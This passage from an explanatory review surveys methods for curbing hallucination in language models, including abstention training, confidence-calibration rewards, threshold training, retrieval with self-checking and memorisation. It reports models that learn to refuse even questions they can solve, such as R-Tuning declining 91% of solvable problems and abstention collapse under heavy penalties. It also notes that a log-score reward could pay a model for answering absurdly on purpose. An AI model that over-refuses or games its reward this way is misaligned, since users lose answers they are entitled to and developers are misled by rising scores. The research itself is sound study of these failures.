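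The improvement also carried over to questions unlike those in training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right ones rose slightly. On CRAG questions that put candidate answers in the prompt ("Which is larger, A or B?"), wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. This suggests that training changed the tendency itself rather than just patching known failures. But all of these tests used single, tidy questions, so we can't tell from them whether the model would still abstain late in a conversation with a user who insists on an answer.

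### Training that encourages guessing

Fine-tuning on correct answers made Llama worse. When answering without documents, it gave 22 more wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per 100 questions than before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues think this is probably because many of the training answers were facts the model didn't know.

If the training examples include an obscure librarian's birthday, the model can memorise that date but can't use it to work out anyone else's. From hundreds of such examples, it can learn to answer birthday questions with a date and never with "I don't know". When Llama had documents to read, fine-tuning added only 5 wrong answers per 100. This fits the explanation, since the documents could supply the missing facts. The support is indirect, though, because the experiment didn't directly compare familiar and unfamiliar training facts.

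An alternative called R-Tuning changes the training examples. In the version Wei and colleagues tested, the model tried each question 256 times, and if it was never right, the researchers replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". This cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1 to 33.5 per 100, but right answers also fell, from 32.1 to 19.9. The model also learned to abstain on problems it could solve. Before training it had solved 83% of GSM8K problems, but afterwards it declined 91% of them and solved 2.4%.

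Rewards for correct answers can also teach a model to guess. In the table, the reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer almost eliminated abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement training for reasoning could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80% on maths problems that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely recovered their ability to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

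That may explain why the reasoning models in AbstentionBench abstained less than the models they came from. It also suggests that the damage comes from what developers include in training and is not an unavoidable effect of reasoning.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

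R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

| | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating q = p. That average is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

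Not every measure of forecasts has this second property. If we replace the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right scores −0.30 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so the model would gain by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier term, the honest answer scores 0.04 on average and the absurd one still scores 0.

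Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on those questions and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
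|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward made the model's confidence less accurate on the other tasks, while the new reward roughly halved the original error. An average gap of 21 points is still large, so a developer who set a confidence threshold of 75% on a new task could not assume that three-quarters of the answers above it would be right.

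This method leaves the false answers in place unless someone acts on the confidence. A reply that gives 12 May with a confidence of 1% still contains a hallucinated date, though the low confidence is a useful warning. An application can hide such replies, but a user who ignores the number is no better off.

### Teaching a model to follow a threshold

Raising the confidence threshold stated in the prompt hardly changed how the small open models in Moon's study behaved. Training can make such a threshold effective, although an early attempt failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a different threshold p into each training prompt, along with the matching penalty of p/(1 − p) points for a wrong answer. The trained model hallucinated about as often at every threshold.

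He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of this failure to the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two abstentions:

| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting the average | −0.5 and +0.5 | −4.5 and +4.5 |
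| After also dividing by the standard deviation | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

After the division, a mistake counts no more under the strict rule than under the lenient one. The size of the penalty still matters in groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare. TruthRL can use the same division because its penalty never changes.

He and colleagues removed the division. The penalties for high thresholds could then outweigh everything else, so they multiplied all rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, where p is the threshold, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training. When b reaches 1, the penalty at a threshold of 90% falls from 9 points to 0.9. The reward for a right answer shrinks by the same factor, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above p.

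The method made a model with 4 billion weights respond to the stated threshold, but the model still fell short of the highest one. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 90% threshold, about 19% of its answers were therefore false, almost twice the 10% a user would have expected.

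### When a model learns to refuse everything

Penalties for wrong answers can backfire badly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Consider a model with a 95% chance of being right on 30 of 100 questions and a 40% chance on the other 70. Averaged over all 100 questions, it scores −1.39 points per question if it answers everything, 0 if it always abstains, and 0.22 if it answers only the 30 easy questions.

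The last policy is the best, but training may not produce it. If the quickest way to lose fewer points is to answer less often overall, the model will start to decline easy questions too. Its average reward will still rise from −1.39 towards 0, so a developer watching that number would see steady improvement.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model can get stuck there. If it answers with probability s, the training signal that could change s is proportional to s(1 − s). That is 0.25 when s is 50%, but about 0.01 when s is 1%, because a model that hardly ever answers gives training few correct answers to reward. Che and colleagues prove that the same factor shrinks the pull on s from a common safeguard against this collapse, a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

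In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion weights stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. A model with 7 billion weights began to recover late in training, but they ran that test only once. TruthRL shows that this collapse isn't inevitable. According to the analysis, it happens only if answering every question loses points on average and different questions share much of the machinery for deciding whether to answer.

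Che and colleagues have the model answer every question in training and state its confidence, much as Damani and colleagues do, and apply the threshold only once the model is in use. This raised accuracy, calibration and the number of questions answered. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, instead adjusts the reward for declining to answer. The reward starts at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right on that question. If the model starts declining too often, the reward falls, to as low as −1.

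### Retrieval and checking

Retrieval doesn't change the weights, but it should help with the birthdays and niche details that training can't make a model know. It doesn't always reduce false answers, though. In the TruthRL experiments, documents raised the untrained Llama's right answers from 32 to 38 per 100 questions, but wrong answers also rose slightly because the model abstained less. Documents reduced the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61 to 47. Llama gave far fewer wrong answers when it had both documents and training to abstain.

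*CalibraRL* (2026) describes another way to train models that answer from documents to abstain. The method measures confidence by the average probability of the tokens in an answer. This could miss some errors, since a model may assign a very high probability to a name it copies from the wrong paragraph.

A model can check its own draft with a method called Chain-of-Verification. It writes questions about the facts in the draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. Without documents, it has only its own memory to check against. Joseph (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore had models answer the questions from retrieved engineering documents and search again when confidence was low.

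The system combining retrieval and checking scored 71.4 on a measure of factual accuracy, compared with 60.8 for retrieval alone and 55.9 for checking alone. Joseph reports an improvement of 28%, which is relative to checking alone; the improvement over retrieval alone is 17%. The system used old models, such as Mistral 7B, and the work first appeared at a conference in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 perform. The ranking is more likely to hold, because retrieval and checking each address a weakness in the other.

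Of the errors that remained in Joseph's study, unclear questions accounted for 12%, outdated standards for 8% and misread design data for 6%. Joseph doesn't explain the other three-quarters. Rechecking the same documents can't reveal that a standard is out of date, and a model that misreads a table once may misread it again. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 often made claims its sources didn't support on HalluHard's research questions.

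A check of the final answer can also miss a false statement in the reasoning behind it. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that correctly advises a bank to reject a mortgage, but cites a limit of 0.7 for a ratio when the real limit is 0.6. The same mistake would lead it to approve an applicant whose ratio is 0.65.

### Remedies for parroting

Newer models no longer make some of the errors that critics cited as evidence of parroting. In Queen and Zou's re-test, they counted letters correctly and could do arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases. In base 8, for example, 7 + 1 is written as 10, and a model that answers 8 is following the familiar base-10 pattern. A correct answer requires applying the rule to an unusual case, so the improvement is evidence of less parroting, unless the models had trained on the published examples.

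Another finding, the reversal curse, had weakened but not disappeared. A model that has learned "A is the mother of B" may be unable to say who B's mother is, because it learned the fact only in the order the text stated it. More varied training text could help by stating the fact both ways. But developers can't write out every fact in every form, and the re-test doesn't show whether extra text or something else caused the partial improvement.

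Models have become worse at choosing random numbers, favouring certain numbers more strongly than before. Parikh similarly found that later releases within several families of models gave the most common word more often. The problem is easy to avoid for random numbers by having the model run a program that generates them, but there is no such program for metaphors about time.

Training rewards may be part of the cause. If people rate "time is a river" highly, a model gets the same reward for writing it the hundredth time as the first, and no extra reward for trying a less common metaphor that is equally good. A developer could score a group of replies together and give extra credit to good ones that differ from the rest. The credit has to depend on quality, or the model will earn it with nonsense. The developer would also have to switch it off for questions with one right answer.

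The most direct way to prevent a model from memorising a passage is to leave it out of the training text. This seems to have worked for Phi 4 in the test by Cooper and colleagues. Removing duplicates is a milder step. A passage that occurs 1,000 times in the training text counts 1,000 times towards the penalty that training reduces, so deleting 999 copies removes most of the pressure to learn it word for word. Famous lines would still appear in the training text through quotations and reviews.

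Newer models don't always memorise less. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B. As with the random numbers, this compares whole models that differ in many ways, so it is much weaker evidence about causes than the experiments on abstention. Some kinds of parroting have faded and others have grown, but we can't tell from this evidence which parts of training caused these changes.

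### What the remedies cost

Most ways to reduce hallucination also lose some right answers. This table compares three changes, per 100 questions:

| Change | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL instead of only a prompt | 33 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with R-Tuning instead of only a prompt | 20 | 12 |
| He and colleagues' model at a threshold of 90% instead of 10% | about 16 | about 14 |

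The first two rows come from the same tests, so TruthRL is clearly the better of the two. The third row can't be compared fairly with them because that model had already learned to skip the questions it was least likely to get right, leaving closer calls. Losing 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones is worthwhile only if a mistake does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good. That is obviously true for a drug dose but may not be for a film recommendation.

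Training takes a lot of computation up front, but afterwards the model needs only one attempt at each question. R-Tuning requires 256 attempts at every training question, or 2.56 million for a set of 10,000. The two-answer consistency check requires no training, but every question then takes three calls to the model instead of one.

Repeated checks take many more model calls when a reply is long. Pesaranghader and Li note that a single score for a whole summary can't show which of its claims is wrong, so the system has to split the summary into separate facts and sample answers about each. With 30 facts and ten samples per fact, one reply needs 300 extra calls. A bank might accept this for a loan document but not for every message in a chat.

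The right choice also depends on why the model is wrong. If it gives last year's interest rate, a search can correct the figure in seconds, while retraining would be slow and costly, and the rate will change again anyway. If the model has the right document and still makes up a figure, a better search won't help. The developer needs to check the output or use a model trained not to make up figures. Someone who rents a closed model usually can't retrain it, which leaves retrieval, checking or switching to another model. The large differences between current models on AA-Omniscience suggest that switching can help more than any prompt instruction.
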